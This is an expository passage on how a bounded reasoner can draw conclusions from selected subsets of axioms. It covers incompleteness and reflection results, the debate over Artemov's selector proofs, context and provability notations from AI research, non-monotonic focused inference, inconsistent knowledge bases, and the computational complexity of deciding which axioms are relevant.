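The meaning of a general negative claim is disputed when a reasoner states it in the language of arithmetic. The "some x" in Der ranges over numbers, and the usual axioms of arithmetic also hold in structures with extra elements larger than all the ordinary numbers. Such an element can satisfy the formula for Proof without coding any real list of sentences. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) argues on this ground that the standard formula for "no proof ends in 0 = 1" is strictly stronger than the claim that no actual proof does. But if x ranges over the ordinary numbers,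 as logicians normally intend, the formula is true exactly when no actual proof ends in 0 = 1.

The extra elements matter for what arithmetic can prove, though. As *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2026) points out, a theory of this kind can settle, for each particular number, whether that number codes a proof of 0 = 1, so a consistent theory can rule out each number individually. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove the general statement that no number codes such a proof.

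### Why the description of the set matters

What a reasoner can *prove* about Der(S, p) depends partly on how she describes S, even though Der(S, p) itself seems to depend only on which sentences are in S. *Arithmetization of metamathematics in a general setting* (Feferman 1960) gave the classic demonstration, using Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers. There are infinitely many of these axioms, since they include a principle of induction for every formula, so a reasoner has to describe them rather than list them all.

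Let α be the ordinary description of Peano Arithmetic's axioms, which a computer can apply by inspecting the form of a sentence. Under Feferman's alternative, α*, a sentence x is an axiom if it satisfies α and the axioms up to x, in order of their number codes, are consistent. If Peano Arithmetic is consistent, the added condition excludes nothing, so α and α* describe the same sentences.

Peano Arithmetic cannot prove that its axioms are consistent if α describes them, by Gödel's theorem. But if α* describes them, it can, and the proof is short. Suppose that there is a proof of 0 = 1 from axioms that fit α*. A proof is finite, so it cites finitely many axioms. Let k be the one with the largest code. Since k fits α*, the axioms up to k are consistent. But every axiom that the proof cites is among the axioms up to k, so those axioms yield 0 = 1 and are not consistent. This is a contradiction,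 so there is no such proof. (Peano Arithmetic can separately rule out a proof of 0 = 1 that cites no axioms at all.)

This does not refute Gödel, because Peano Arithmetic cannot prove that the two descriptions coincide. It can prove that any finite collection of its own axioms is consistent, so for each particular axiom, it can prove that the axiom fits α*. But it cannot prove the general statement that *every* axiom fits α*. If it could, it could turn the easy consistency proof for α* into one for α.

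Feferman, in *My route to arithmetization*, recalls that he wanted to find out which descriptions Gödel's theorem applies to. He concluded that consistency is unprovable if the description has the form "there is a number that verifies that x is an axiom", where the verification can be checked mechanically. The description α* does not have this form, because confirming that x fits it would require showing that no proof of a contradiction exists among the axioms up to x.

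The definition of a proof can cause the same trouble as the description of the axioms. Pianigiani (2025), in *Second incompleteness theorem*, discusses the logician J. Barkley Rosser's definition, under which a proof of p counts only if no proof of "not p" has a smaller code. In a consistent theory this condition excludes no proofs, but it allows an easy proof that 0 = 1 has no proof that counts. *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024) lists three choices that a consistency statement depends on: the formula for provability, the formula for consistency, and the coding.

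Both examples look contrived, since their definitions mention consistency. *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (Henk and Pakhomov, 2016) studies an example whose definition does not. "Slow" provability allows induction for formulas of complexity n only if a certain very fast-growing function has a value at n. The function always has a value, so slow and ordinary provability yield the same theorems, but Peano Arithmetic can prove neither of these facts. The statement that slow provability never yields a contradiction is weaker than ordinary consistency, but Peano Arithmetic still cannot prove it.

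The logician Georg Kreisel thought that Feferman should have looked for the natural or "canonical" way to present a set of axioms instead of studying unnatural ones. Feferman found this criticism irritating but admitted it was partly fair, and in the 1980s he developed an account based on how people generate formal systems in practice. Kreisel also argued that a formula hardly expresses "x is a theorem" unless simple laws of proof are provable for it. Provability under α* fails one such law, that if p is derivable, then so is the statement that p is derivable. *On a Theorem by Bezboruah & Shepherdson* (2026) rejects Kreisel's argument, so there is no agreement that these laws determine what a formula means.

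Kreisel's preference for natural descriptions seems right for a bounded reasoner, whatever one thinks of his argument about meaning. Suppose the owner finds her cellar floor dry and adds a tenth axiom, "not WetCellar", which makes her axioms inconsistent. She could decide to reason from "each axiom such that the axioms up to it are consistent", and she would know without checking that this set is consistent. But she would not know whether it included the tenth axiom until she had tested all ten together, which is the kind of work she hoped to avoid. If she reasons from "the axioms that contain BurstPipe" instead, she has no guarantee of consistency, but she can tell whether an axiom belongs by looking at that axiom alone.

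### Notations for reasoning about axiom sets

Artificial intelligence researchers have built several notations for stating that something follows from a chosen set of axioms. These notations differ in what their variables can range over. In logic programming, a program is a set of axioms, and running it means searching for a proof. Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, normally works from a single set of axioms. In 1982, Kenneth Bowen and Robert Kowalski proposed a relation demo(Theory, Goal), which holds if the goal is provable from the named theory. Bowen (1985) described an extension of Prolog in which variables can have theories and names of sentences as values.

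The owner can therefore ask for a theory T such that demo(T, WetCellar), which is close to asking the program to select axioms. If she has stored one theory about plumbing, one about gutters and one about errands, the program can try each in turn, but the notation doesn't indicate that it should try plumbing before errands. The notation is also poorly suited to negative and universal claims, such as "no theory about errands is sufficient", because Prolog usually treats a goal as false when its search ends without a proof, and gives no answer if the search never ends.

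John McCarthy's relation ist(c, p) means that the proposition p is true in the context c. *Notes on Formalizing Context* treats contexts as objects in the language, so a reasoner can quantify over them and relate what is true in one to what is true in another. McCarthy and Buvac (1997), in *Formalizing Context (Expanded Notes)*, call formulas that relate contexts in this way "lifting formulas". For example, the owner might accept that if BurstPipe is true in the context of her plumber's message, then it is true in the context of her house. *The Use of Situation Theory in Context Modeling* notes that any such formula is itself asserted within some outer context.

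According to the same survey, McCarthy does not define a context. This makes ist flexible, but a context need not be a set of axioms, so the owner cannot in general ask how many axioms it contains or how long a proof from it would be. Truth in a context may also differ from derivability. Neither SlowWalk nor "not SlowWalk" is derivable from {A4, A5}, but if a context is a complete situation, one of the two must be true in it.

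*Prolegomena to a Theory of Formal Reasoning* (Weyhrauch, 1978) presents FOL, a program that keeps the two kinds of claim in separate theories. One theory might contain the nine axioms about the cellar, and a second, called a metatheory, can contain names for the sentences of the first. Variables in the metatheory can range over sentences and proofs, whereas the cellar theory has no variables for its own sentences. Weyhrauch also attached "simulation structures" to theories. These are computable partial models that let the program calculate some answers instead of proving them.

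Modal logic offers a more compact notation, in which □ₛp means that p is derivable from the set S. The box is an operator, so it attaches directly to a sentence and not to a name of one. In propositional modal logic, a reasoner can't quantify over the sentence or the set, because the index S is part of the symbol. With nine axioms she would need 512 boxes, one for each subset. To state monotonicity she would need a separate law for each of the 19,171 pairs in which one set properly contains the other, whereas with Der one law with variables is enough. Henk and Pakhomov use a box whose index is a variable, but their box abbreviates an arithmetical formula with number codes, so it has the expressive power of a predicate.

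### The paradox of unrestricted predicates

The inability of a modal operator to apply to names looks like a defect, but it protects against a paradox that Richard Montague published in 1963. Let N be a predicate of sentences, read as "is necessary", "is known" or "is provable". Suppose that a theory includes enough arithmetic to code its own sentences, and that it has two principles:

- Truth: for every sentence p, the theory proves "if N('p'), then p".
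- Necessitation: whenever the theory proves p, it also proves N('p').

Number codes make it possible to construct a sentence d that is provably equivalent to "not N('d')". By Truth, if N('d') then d, and therefore not N('d'). So N('d') implies its own negation and must be false. Because d is equivalent to "not N('d')", the theory has now proved d. By Necessitation it also proves N('d'), which contradicts "not N('d')".

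Montague and Hilary Putnam recommended treating necessity as an operator. The self-referential sentence d cannot be constructed in propositional modal logic, because no sentence there can contain a name of itself. Grim (1993), in *Operators in the paradox of the knower*, describes this as the current wisdom and argues that it is seriously incomplete, because an operator gives no protection if the language has some other means of self-reference. Grim also lists several philosophers and logicians who had already shown that some ways of treating necessity as a predicate avoid paradox.

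In 1986, Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque proposed a solution that restricts the principles instead of the language. They translated modal formulas into a language with a predicate, so that "□p" becomes "N('p')", and applied principles such as Truth only to these translations. The sentence d still exists, but it doesn't translate any modal formula, so the argument can't apply the principles to it, and the resulting theory is consistent. A reasoner can still quantify over all sentences, but it has no general principles about those that aren't translations.

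The relation Der has its own safeguard against contradiction, because it names the set of axioms. Suppose the owner adds to her beliefs, for every p, the principle "if Der({A4, A5}, p), then p". She can then follow Montague's argument far enough to prove the corresponding d. But her proof uses the new principle, which is not in {A4, A5}, so it does not show that d is derivable from {A4, A5}, and no contradiction follows. She cannot in general prove the same principle for the whole set of axioms she is currently reasoning from. Löb's theorem gives the exact limit.

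## When is a conclusion drawn from part of one's knowledge safe to accept?

The owner of the cellar can derive WetCellar from A4 and A5 without looking at her other seven axioms. Standard logic is monotonic, so those seven can't invalidate the derivation, and her conclusion can be false only if an axiom she used is false. Reasoning from a small set saves her time and also leaves fewer axioms that could make her wrong. Suppose that, taking everything she knows into account, she is 95% sure of each axiom. The two axioms about the pipe then justify at least 90% confidence that the cellar is wet, while the three on the route through the gutter guarantee only 85%.

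If she has the derivation, she can replay it, asserting A4, then A5, then WetCellar, without reasoning about derivability. The same is true in arithmetic. For any particular number m and sentence p, Peano Arithmetic proves "if m codes a proof of p, then p". If m does code such a proof, Peano Arithmetic can prove p by the same steps. If it doesn't, Peano Arithmetic can verify this by calculation, and the conditional is true because its first half is false. Artemov (2025), in *Non-Compact Proofs*, calls this principle explicit reflection and traces it to work by Gödel in 1938 that was not published until 1995.

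### When the reasoner has no proof in hand

A bounded reasoner often knows that a proof exists without having it. She may have kept a theorem but discarded its proof to save space, or she may rely on a program that reports only "derivable". She then knows Der(S, p), that p is derivable from S, and to conclude p she needs the reflection principle "if Der(S, p), then p". She could instead search for the proof, but she may not have time.

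Martin Löb showed in 1955 that she can't prove this principle once for everything she accepts. Let T be a theory that includes enough arithmetic for reasoning about proofs and whose axioms a computer can recognise. Der must also describe those axioms in an ordinary way, not in Feferman's contrived way.

- Löb's theorem: if T proves "if Der(T, p), then p", then T proves p.

So T can prove the reflection principle only for sentences that it proves anyway, for which the principle is unnecessary. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose that T proves "if Der(T, p), then p", and add "not p" to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that p is not derivable from T. Since p is derivable from T exactly when the enlarged theory is inconsistent, the enlarged theory has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must then be inconsistent, which means that T proves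 p.

Someone who trusts T can still adopt the reflection principle for T as a set of new axioms. The resulting theory is stronger, but Löb's theorem applies to it too, so if it is consistent, it does not prove every instance of its own reflection principle.

### Reflection for a finite set of axioms

Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove about the whole of itself, but the limits are much weaker for finite parts of the theory, such as a selected set of axioms. In 1952 Andrzej Mostowski proved that, for each finite set S of Peano Arithmetic's axioms, Peano Arithmetic proves that S is consistent. Detlefsen (2001), in *reflexivity of PA*, recalls that Mostowski used this to show that Peano Arithmetic has no finite axiomatisation. If finitely many of its axioms yielded all its theorems, it would prove its own consistency.

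The proof relies on the fact that true axioms cannot lead to a falsehood such as 0 = 1. It cannot use a single definition of truth, because Alfred Tarski showed that no formula of arithmetic defines truth for all sentences of arithmetic. For each number n, the proof can instead use a formula Trₙ that defines truth for sentences of complexity up to n, where complexity measures how "for all" and "there is" alternate.

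1. Choose n large enough to cover the axioms in S and all the formulas inside them.
2. A derivation from S might contain formulas more complex than n. Gerhard Gentzen found a way to rewrite derivations without such detours, and Peano Arithmetic can verify that it works. Any derivation of 0 = 1 from S therefore has a rewritten version that stays within n.
3. Peano Arithmetic proves each axiom A in S, and also that A is equivalent to Trₙ('A'). So it proves that every axiom in S satisfies Trₙ.
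4. The rules of inference preserve Trₙ. By induction on the length of the rewritten derivation, its conclusion satisfies Trₙ too.
5. The sentence 0 = 1 does not satisfy Trₙ, so it is not derivable from S.

A proof sketch in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* leaves out the rewriting and uses a truth formula chosen for each derivation. But a proof in Peano Arithmetic of a single sentence about all derivations from S needs one formula fixed in advance, which step 2 makes possible.

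The theorem also holds for theories that add further arithmetical axioms to Peano Arithmetic, and this yields the reflection principle. Let S be a finite set of Peano Arithmetic's axioms and p any sentence of arithmetic. Peano Arithmetic with "not p" added as an axiom proves that S together with "not p" is consistent. If p were derivable from S, then S together with "not p" would be inconsistent, so the enlarged theory proves that p is not derivable from S. Peano Arithmetic on its own therefore proves "if not p, then not Der(S, p)", which is equivalent to "if Der(S, p), then p".

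Mostowski's theorem provides the consistency proof here, and the reflection principle follows from it. The argument for Löb's theorem used the same link between derivability and consistency in the other direction, going from a reflection principle to a consistency proof that Gödel's theorem rules out.

To apply this result to the cellar, we can add the owner's eight symbols to the language of arithmetic, allow them in the induction principle, and add her nine axioms. She can then prove, for any of her 512 possible selections S and any goal p, that if p is derivable from S, then p. If a reliable program reports that WetCellar is derivable from {A4, A5}, she can accept that the cellar is wet without seeing the proof. Löb's theorem therefore doesn't prevent her from reasoning from any particular selection.

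But she has to use axioms from outside the set. If a consistent S contains enough arithmetic to reason about proofs, it can't prove the reflection principle for itself in general. Artemov notes that the induction axioms needed to work with Trₙ grow with n, so a more complex selected set needs more support from outside.

### Why one sentence cannot cover every finite set

If Peano Arithmetic proves that each finite set of its axioms is consistent, it might seem able to prove its own consistency. Any proof of 0 = 1 would cite only finitely many axioms, and those axioms would form an inconsistent finite set. The mistake lies in where the word "every" goes. Three statements are easy to confuse:

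- For each finite S, Peano Arithmetic proves that S is consistent. This is Mostowski's theorem.
- Peano Arithmetic proves that, for every finite S, there is a proof in Peano Arithmetic that S is consistent. This is also true, as Heck (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, points out.
- Peano Arithmetic proves that every finite S is consistent. This is false if Peano Arithmetic is consistent, because the argument about 0 = 1 would then give it a proof of its own consistency.

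Mostowski's proofs do not combine into one because each Trₙ is a different truth formula. A single proof covering every finite set would need a formula in which n was a variable, and Heck observes that no such formula is available. Heck also describes a strange consequence for the fragments of Peano Arithmetic, where the nth fragment allows induction only for formulas of complexity up to n. Peano Arithmetic proves that each particular fragment is consistent, yet adding the claim that some fragment is inconsistent creates no contradiction.

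A reasoner can still write a program that takes any finite S and prints a proof of the reflection principle for S, and Peano Arithmetic can prove that the program always succeeds. To use the principle for a particular S, she runs the program and replays the proof. To conclude in one step that the principle holds for every S, she would have to infer truth from provability in Peano Arithmetic as a whole, and Löb's theorem prevents her from justifying that inference within Peano Arithmetic.

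### Does Peano Arithmetic prove its own consistency after all?

Sergei Artemov argues that a program of this kind, together with a proof that it always works, is a legitimate way to prove a general claim. He calls the combination a selector proof. His 2026 survey, *Provability of Consistency*, uses the example that the product of two polynomials is a polynomial. A standard formula gives the coefficients of the product, and for each pair of polynomials arithmetic can prove that the result is correct. Mathematicians accept this as a proof of the general claim, although it yields a separate formal proof for each pair.

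For consistency, the program takes a derivation and finds an upper bound n on the complexity of its formulas. It then constructs a proof that every line satisfies Trₙ and that 0 = 1 does not, so the derivation does not end in 0 = 1. The program can choose n after inspecting the derivation, so it needs no rewriting step. Peano Arithmetic proves that the program succeeds for every derivation.

Artemov's 2025 paper explains why this doesn't contradict Gödel's theorem. He calls a selector proof compact if all the proof's outputs, the proofs that the program produces, use axioms from one finite set W. In that case, reflection for W turns the selector proof into an ordinary proof of the general statement in Peano Arithmetic. Artemov credits this observation to Elijah Gadsby. Since Peano Arithmetic has no ordinary proof of its own consistency, it has no compact selector proof of its consistency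 either. Artemov's own proof is non-compact, because more complex derivations require more induction axioms. He concludes that Gödel's theorem rules out only compact proofs, and that Peano Arithmetic does prove its own consistency.

The critics mostly accept the mathematics but deny that it amounts to a proof of consistency. Heck considers the statement that, for every n, a theory proves that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 from its axioms. A weak fragment of arithmetic proves this statement about every theory that contains basic arithmetic, even Peano Arithmetic with 0 = 1 added as an axiom. If the theory is inconsistent, it proves everything, including that n does not code such a proof. If it is consistent, n does not code such a proof, and the theory can prove this by calculation. Since the statement holds even of inconsistent theories, it can hardly express consistency.

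Artemov replied that Heck had attacked a technical notion that Artemov himself had rejected, not his proposal. Heck answered that Artemov's proof was just an informal proof of that notion. In the 2026 survey, Artemov requires a selector proof to formalise a sound mathematical argument, which excludes programs that exploit an inconsistency. He adds that his opponents rely on a similar judgement when they dismiss Rosser's provable version of consistency as contrived. That comparison is fair, but the formal theorem would hold even if the theory were inconsistent, so the reason to believe the theory is consistent has to come from the informal argument.

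In *Properties of Selector Proofs*, Gadsby (2025) takes no side but proves a result that helps settle how much the formal part achieves. A theory T has a selector proof that a theory W is consistent exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then W is consistent". If W is T, this conditional is trivial. The result also explains why Peano Arithmetic has no selector proof that it remains consistent when its ordinary consistency statement is added as an axiom. Selector proofs are still useful for showing that one theory is consistent if another is.

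On the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list in 2019, Timothy Chow objected to Artemov's remark that a scheme is "finitarily provable" if each of its instances is. If anyone proved by any means that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, each instance would be provable by calculation, so the conjecture would count as finitarily provable. The definition of a selector proof avoids this problem by requiring Peano Arithmetic to prove that the program always works.

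Anton Freund argued that David Hilbert, whose programme Artemov hopes to revive, wanted to know not only that a theory is consistent but also that if it proves every number has some checkable property, then every number does have it. The ordinary consistency statement guarantees this, because a counterexample could be confirmed by calculation, and the theory would then prove both the general claim and its denial. Artemov's version of consistency does not provide this guarantee.

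Freund's objection matters most to a reasoner who no longer has her proofs. She wants to infer p from "p is derivable". *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, which extends Artemov's method to other theories, acknowledges that selector proofs provide no general way to do this. Löb's limit still applies, whatever one calls Artemov's result.

### Rules with exceptions

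So far, nothing the reasoner ignored could overturn her conclusion. But many everyday rules have exceptions. A burst pipe usually makes a cellar wet, but not if someone has closed the main valve. If the owner reads A4 as a rule of this kind, she could reach a false conclusion by ignoring what she knows about the valve.

In the standard example, a reasoner accepts that birds usually fly, that penguins are usually birds and that penguins usually do not fly. She also knows that Pip is a bird and a penguin. If she considers only that Pip is a bird, she will conclude that Pip flies, but if she considers both facts, she should conclude that Pip doesn't. Logics in which a new fact can remove a conclusion are called non-monotonic.

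It matters whether the reasoner ignores a fact about Pip or one of her general rules. In *Focused Inference and System P*, Wilhelm and Kern-Isberner (2021) study what happens when she ignores rules. System P is a standard set of laws for reasoning with rules that have exceptions. We can define the conclusions it allows by ranking possible worlds by how implausible they are. A ranking fits the rule "if A, then usually B" if some world where A and B are both true is more plausible than every world where A is true and B is false. A new rule follows from a set of rules if every ranking that fits the whole set also fits the new rule.

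Adding a rule can only exclude rankings, so it never removes a conclusion. The logic is therefore monotonic with respect to rules, though not with respect to facts about Pip. This property is usually called semi-monotony. A reasoner who ignores some of her rules may miss an answer, but any answer she does reach is also supported by her full set of rules.

Wilhelm and Kern-Isberner use this property to answer questions from a gradually widening set of rules. The reasoner starts with the rules that share a symbol with the question. If these don't give the answer, she adds every rule that shares a symbol with the rules she already has, and so on. In their example there are eight rules about birds, penguins, salamanders and amphibians. To the question whether flying animals are usually not penguins, three rules give the answer:

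- Birds usually fly.
- Penguins are usually birds.
- Penguins usually do not fly.

In the most plausible worlds where an animal is a penguin, it is a bird that does not fly. Because birds usually fly, there is a more plausible world where the animal is a flying bird and not a penguin. So flying animals are usually not penguins, and the other five rules cannot change this. Deciding whether winged animals usually fly takes a second round, which brings in six of the eight rules, including the rule that an individual is usually a bird.

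A focus that changes with the question can stop a reasoner from combining her answers. Suppose her rules are "usually a", "if a, then usually d", "if d, then usually b" and "if a and b, then usually c". In the first round she can conclude "if a, then usually b" and "if a and b, then usually c". But when she asks whether c usually holds if a does, she does not select the rule from d to b, because it mentions neither a nor c. So she can't conclude "if a, then usually c", although it follows by the law of cut from the two answers she already has. A wider focus solves the problem here, but longer chains of rules cause the same failure at any fixed width.

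The argument that the method is faster comes from a complexity analysis, not from experiments. Answering a question directly from n rules takes on the order of n² tests of whether a formula is satisfiable. If the first round gives the answer, the number of tests depends only on the few rules in that round. In the worst case, the reasoner widens her focus many times before it covers every rule, which can take on the order of n³ tests. The method is therefore faster only if the rules that matter are close to the question.

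The guarantee about ignored rules does not cover leaving out facts about the case. The rules support both "if Pip is a bird, Pip usually flies" and "if Pip is a bird and a penguin, Pip usually does not fly". Someone who knows that Pip is a penguin but reasons only from the fact that Pip is a bird will conclude that Pip usually flies, even though her full knowledge supports the opposite conclusion. To be safe, she has to include every fact about Pip that could change the answer, so she needs a way to recognise those facts.

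System P is also safe partly because it is very cautious. From the rule that birds usually fly, most people would conclude that red birds usually fly. System P does not allow this conclusion, because some rankings that fit the rule make red birds exceptional. Judea Pearl's System Z (1990) allows it by treating every world as being as plausible as the rules permit, but this makes it unsafe to ignore rules. Without the rule that penguins usually do not fly, System Z treats penguins like other birds and implies that they fly, and adding the rule reverses the answer. Wilhelm and Kern-Isberner leave the harder problem of extending their method to System Z for future work.

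Some less cautious methods do let a reasoner safely ignore part of her knowledge, under stricter conditions. *c-Core closure and syntax splitting* (Wilhelm, Kern-Isberner and Beierle, 2026) presents one with a property called conditional syntax splitting. Roughly, if two parts of her knowledge base share only certain symbols, she can answer a question about one part without consulting the other, provided the question already settles whether those symbols are true. However, she first has to know that her knowledge base divides this way.

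### Inconsistent knowledge

Ignoring axioms can even help when a knowledge base contradicts itself. Suppose again that the owner has found the floor dry and added "not WetCellar", now called A10, to her nine axioms. The ten axioms are inconsistent, so in standard logic she can derive any sentence from them, including ones unrelated to the cellar. She can avoid this by reasoning only from a consistent part of them, but her answer then depends on which part she picks. {A4, A5} yields WetCellar, while {A10} yields "not WetCellar" and {A4, A10} yields that the pipe has not burst.

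Of the 1,024 subsets of the ten axioms, 848 are consistent. WetCellar follows from 176 of these, "not WetCellar" from 336, and neither from the remaining 336. Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor suggested in 1970 accepting only what follows from every maximal consistent subset. A consistent subset is maximal if adding any other axiom would make it inconsistent. The owner's axioms have seven such subsets. One leaves out A10, and each of the other six leaves out one axiom from the gutter route and one from the pipe route. A8 and A9 are in all seven, so she can conclude that there is a market, but she can conclude nothing about whether the cellar is wet. The policy is sensible, but to follow it she must examine her whole knowledge base, which a bounded reasoner usually can't do.

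Huang, van Harmelen and ten Teije proposed a more practical method in *Reasoning with Inconsistent Ontologies* (2005). An ontology here is a knowledge base that defines terms and the relations between them. A selection function picks a small set of axioms for a question, then larger and larger sets, for example by following shared symbols. At each stage, the reasoner checks whether the set is consistent and whether it yields the goal or its negation. She stops as soon as a consistent set gives an answer. If the set becomes inconsistent first, she must give up or drop some axioms.

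For the goal WetCellar, selection by shared symbols starts with A2, A4 and A10. This set is consistent and contains "not WetCellar", so the owner concludes that the cellar is dry. If she asks whether the pipe has burst, the function selects A4 and A5, and she concludes that it has. The second set is also consistent, but her two answers together contradict A4, the axiom that a burst pipe makes the cellar wet, even though she used A4 for both. Her beliefs are then fragmented, much as Lewis's were about the street and the railway in Princeton.

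The method's answer about the cellar is plausible, since the owner has seen the floor and has only a message about the pipe. But the method reached it because A10 shares a symbol with the goal, not because seeing the floor is better evidence. Suppose she had recorded the same observation as two axioms, "DryFloor" and "DryFloor→not WetCellar". The first selection would then contain A2, A4 and the new conditional, which together don't settle whether the cellar is wet. The next selection would add A1, A5 and DryFloor, making the set inconsistent, and she would have no answer until she decided which axiom to drop.

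## What makes a fact relevant to a question?

The owner of the cellar could select axioms by their relevance to her question instead of by shared symbols, but she would need to know what makes an axiom relevant. Logicians, probability theorists and linguists have proposed different answers. We can test them on the original nine axioms, where A1 to A5 clearly bear on whether the cellar is wet, and the other four, about the umbrella, the slow walk, the day of the week and the market, do not.

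### Definitions based on proofs

Calling an axiom relevant to a goal whenever some proof of the goal uses it is too broad, because it makes all nine axioms relevant to WetCellar. The owner can include A8 in her derivation as a line that no later line depends on. Even if we ban such lines, she can still use A8 if her rules cover the word "and". She can combine it with WetCellar to get "Tuesday and WetCellar", then infer WetCellar from that. A8 now contributes to a later line, although Tuesday has nothing to do with the cellar.

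The number of facts that such detours make relevant depends on the proof system. Haifani, Tourret and Weidenbach, in *Generalized Completeness for SOS Resolution and its Application to a New Notion of Relevance* (2021), use resolution, which adds the negation of the goal to the axioms and looks for a contradiction. They call a clause semi-relevant if it occurs in some proof of the contradiction, and they require every clause in such a proof to be used in a later step. A8 and A9 yield Market, but no clause contains "not Market", so this derivation cannot lead to a contradiction. Only A1 to A5 and the negated goal are semi-relevant.

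Semi-relevance has a practical use for German car manufacturers, who describe their product ranges as sets of clauses. A customer who asks whether a car can have a certain part is in effect asking whether the clauses for that part are semi-relevant. But resolution proofs can still contain detours. If the owner also believed WetCellar→DampBoxes and DampBoxes→WetCellar, a proof could go from the wet cellar to the damp boxes and back before it reached the contradiction. Both rules would be semi-relevant, though neither would help her learn anything about the cellar.

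A stricter definition counts an axiom as relevant only if *every* proof of the goal uses it. Equivalently, the goal can no longer be derived once we remove the axiom, so we can check each axiom with one test. In the cellar example, no axiom is relevant by this definition, even though the owner needs some axioms to derive WetCellar. Without A5 she can still argue from the rain, and without A3 she can still argue from the pipe. The more independent evidence she has for a conclusion, the less of that evidence the definition counts as relevant.

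The best of these definitions counts an axiom as relevant if it belongs to some minimal sufficient set. The minimal sufficient sets for WetCellar are {A1, A2, A3} and {A4, A5}, so the relevant axioms are A1 to A5. The definition also excludes the two rules about damp boxes, because any sufficient set that contains them is still sufficient without them.

This definition still gives odd results when the knowledge base is inconsistent. Suppose the owner keeps A10, "not WetCellar", and asks whether she has an umbrella with her. In standard logic a contradiction implies everything, so {A4, A5, A10} is sufficient for Umbrella. It is also minimal, because any two of the three are consistent and don't mention umbrellas, which makes the burst pipe relevant to whether she has an umbrella.

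Even when the axioms are consistent, the definition doesn't account for how much a fact shortens a proof. Suppose the owner stores the lemma Rain→WetCellar, which A1 and A2 already imply. She can now derive WetCellar from Rain in three lines instead of five. The lemma and A3 form a new minimal sufficient set, so the definition counts the lemma as relevant, but no more relevant than A1 or A2.

In other cases the definition excludes a useful lemma altogether. Let A1 and A2 be general rules that hold on every day, and suppose the owner wants to establish three things at once:

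- that the gutter was full on the 1st, when it rained
- that the cellar was wet on the 2nd, a dry day when someone filled the gutter with a hose
- that the cellar was wet on each of the thirty rainy days that followed

She needs A1 for the 1st and A2 for the 2nd, so every sufficient set contains both. Since they imply the lemma, no minimal set contains it. But the lemma saves her a step on each of the thirty rainy days. An axiom can therefore be logically superfluous and still be among the most useful to have in mind. Minimal sufficient sets show which axioms are enough to prove a goal, but a bounded reasoner also cares how many steps the proof takes.

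### The difficulty of testing for relevance

No algorithm can decide, for every first-order knowledge base, whether an axiom belongs to some minimal sufficient set. The proof uses a single axiom, θ→q, and the goal q, where θ is any first-order sentence and q is a sentence letter that does not occur in θ.

1. Suppose θ is valid, meaning true in every case. Then θ is provable from no axioms, and modus ponens yields q. Without the axiom, q is not derivable, because q can be false. So {θ→q} is a minimal sufficient set, and the axiom is relevant.
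2. Suppose θ is not valid. Then θ is false in some case. Since q does not occur in θ, we can make q false in that case as well. The axiom θ→q is then true and q is false, so q does not follow. There is no sufficient set, and the axiom is not relevant.

The axiom is therefore relevant exactly when θ is valid. By Church's theorem no algorithm decides validity, so none decides relevance.

A small change to the example shows that no procedure can even eventually confirm every true claim of relevance. Take two axioms, p and (p or θ)→q, where neither p nor q occurs in θ. If θ is valid, the second axiom yields q alone. If θ is not valid, both axioms are needed to derive q. So p is relevant exactly when θ is *not* valid, and no procedure can confirm this in every case where it is true. Such a procedure does exist for semi-relevance, a looser notion. Haifani and colleagues prove that a clause is semi-relevant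 exactly when a contradiction can be reached by steps that each use that clause or something derived from it, so a systematic search for such steps will eventually succeed if the clause is semi-relevant.

In propositional logic, an algorithm can answer every such question, but doing so takes a lot of computation. Researchers usually study these questions through minimal unsatisfiable subsets, which are sets of clauses that cannot all be true together but could be if any one were removed. If the axioms are consistent, we can find the minimal sufficient sets for a goal by adding the goal's negation to the axioms, finding the minimal unsatisfiable subsets, and removing the negated goal from each.

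*QBF as an Alternative to Courcelle's Theorem* (2018) notes that deciding whether a clause belongs to some minimal unsatisfiable subset is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ. Problems in this class involve deciding whether some choice works against every possible response, and most researchers think the hardest of them are harder than ordinary propositional reasoning. The paper gives the same complexity for reasoning from effects to causes, when the task is to decide whether a hypothesis belongs to at least one explanation of an observation.

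Liberatore, in *Redundancy in Logic I*, gives a short proof of the difficulty. Let Γ be a set of clauses about two groups of symbols, X and Y, and ask whether we can fix truth values for X so that no values for Y make all of Γ true. This is a typical Σ₂ᵖ question. Liberatore turns it into a question about one clause, w, by building a set that contains:

- for each symbol x in X, the two clauses x and "not x"
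- the clause w
- for each clause γ in Γ, the clause w→γ

The clauses x and "not x" already contradict each other, so a minimal unsatisfiable subset that contains w can include at most one of them. Choosing one from each pair amounts to choosing truth values for X. Given that choice, w and the conditionals lead to a contradiction exactly when no values for Y make Γ true. So w belongs to a minimal unsatisfiable subset if and only if the answer to the original question is yes. Unlike these clauses, a knowledge base is often consistent, but adding "or u" to every clause makes the set consistent, and the same argument then shows how hard it is to find out which axioms can help derive u.

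Liberatore also shows that deciding whether a clause is indispensable is only NP-complete, because a single test settles it. A reasoner with limited memory would most like to know whether some set of at most k axioms is sufficient, and deciding that is again Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

It is easier to find one minimal sufficient set than to find out whether a given axiom belongs to any such set. The owner can go through her nine axioms in order and drop each one if the remaining axioms are still sufficient. She drops A1, A2 and A3, keeps A4 and A5, and drops the rest. If she starts from A9 and works backwards, she ends up with {A1, A2, A3}. Either order takes nine derivability tests, and the early ones use almost the whole knowledge base, which she wanted to avoid. To verify a candidate set, she has to check that it is sufficient and that no smaller part of it is. *Axiom Pinpointing* (2020), a survey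 of methods for finding such sets, reports that for propositional clauses this check is complete for Dᵖ, a class of problems that combine a question of satisfiability with one of unsatisfiability.

The difficulty remains even when the axioms are very simple. Each cellar axiom, written as a clause, has at most two alternatives, and a computer can test derivability quickly for clauses like these. But *Simple minimally unsatisfiable subsets of 2-CNFs* (2026) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether such a set contains a minimal unsatisfiable subset of certain simple kinds. The paper generalises an earlier result about subsets with exactly one more clause than symbols. Both routes to WetCellar are of that kind. The route through the pipe, for example, has three clauses (A4, A5 and the negated goal) and two symbols.

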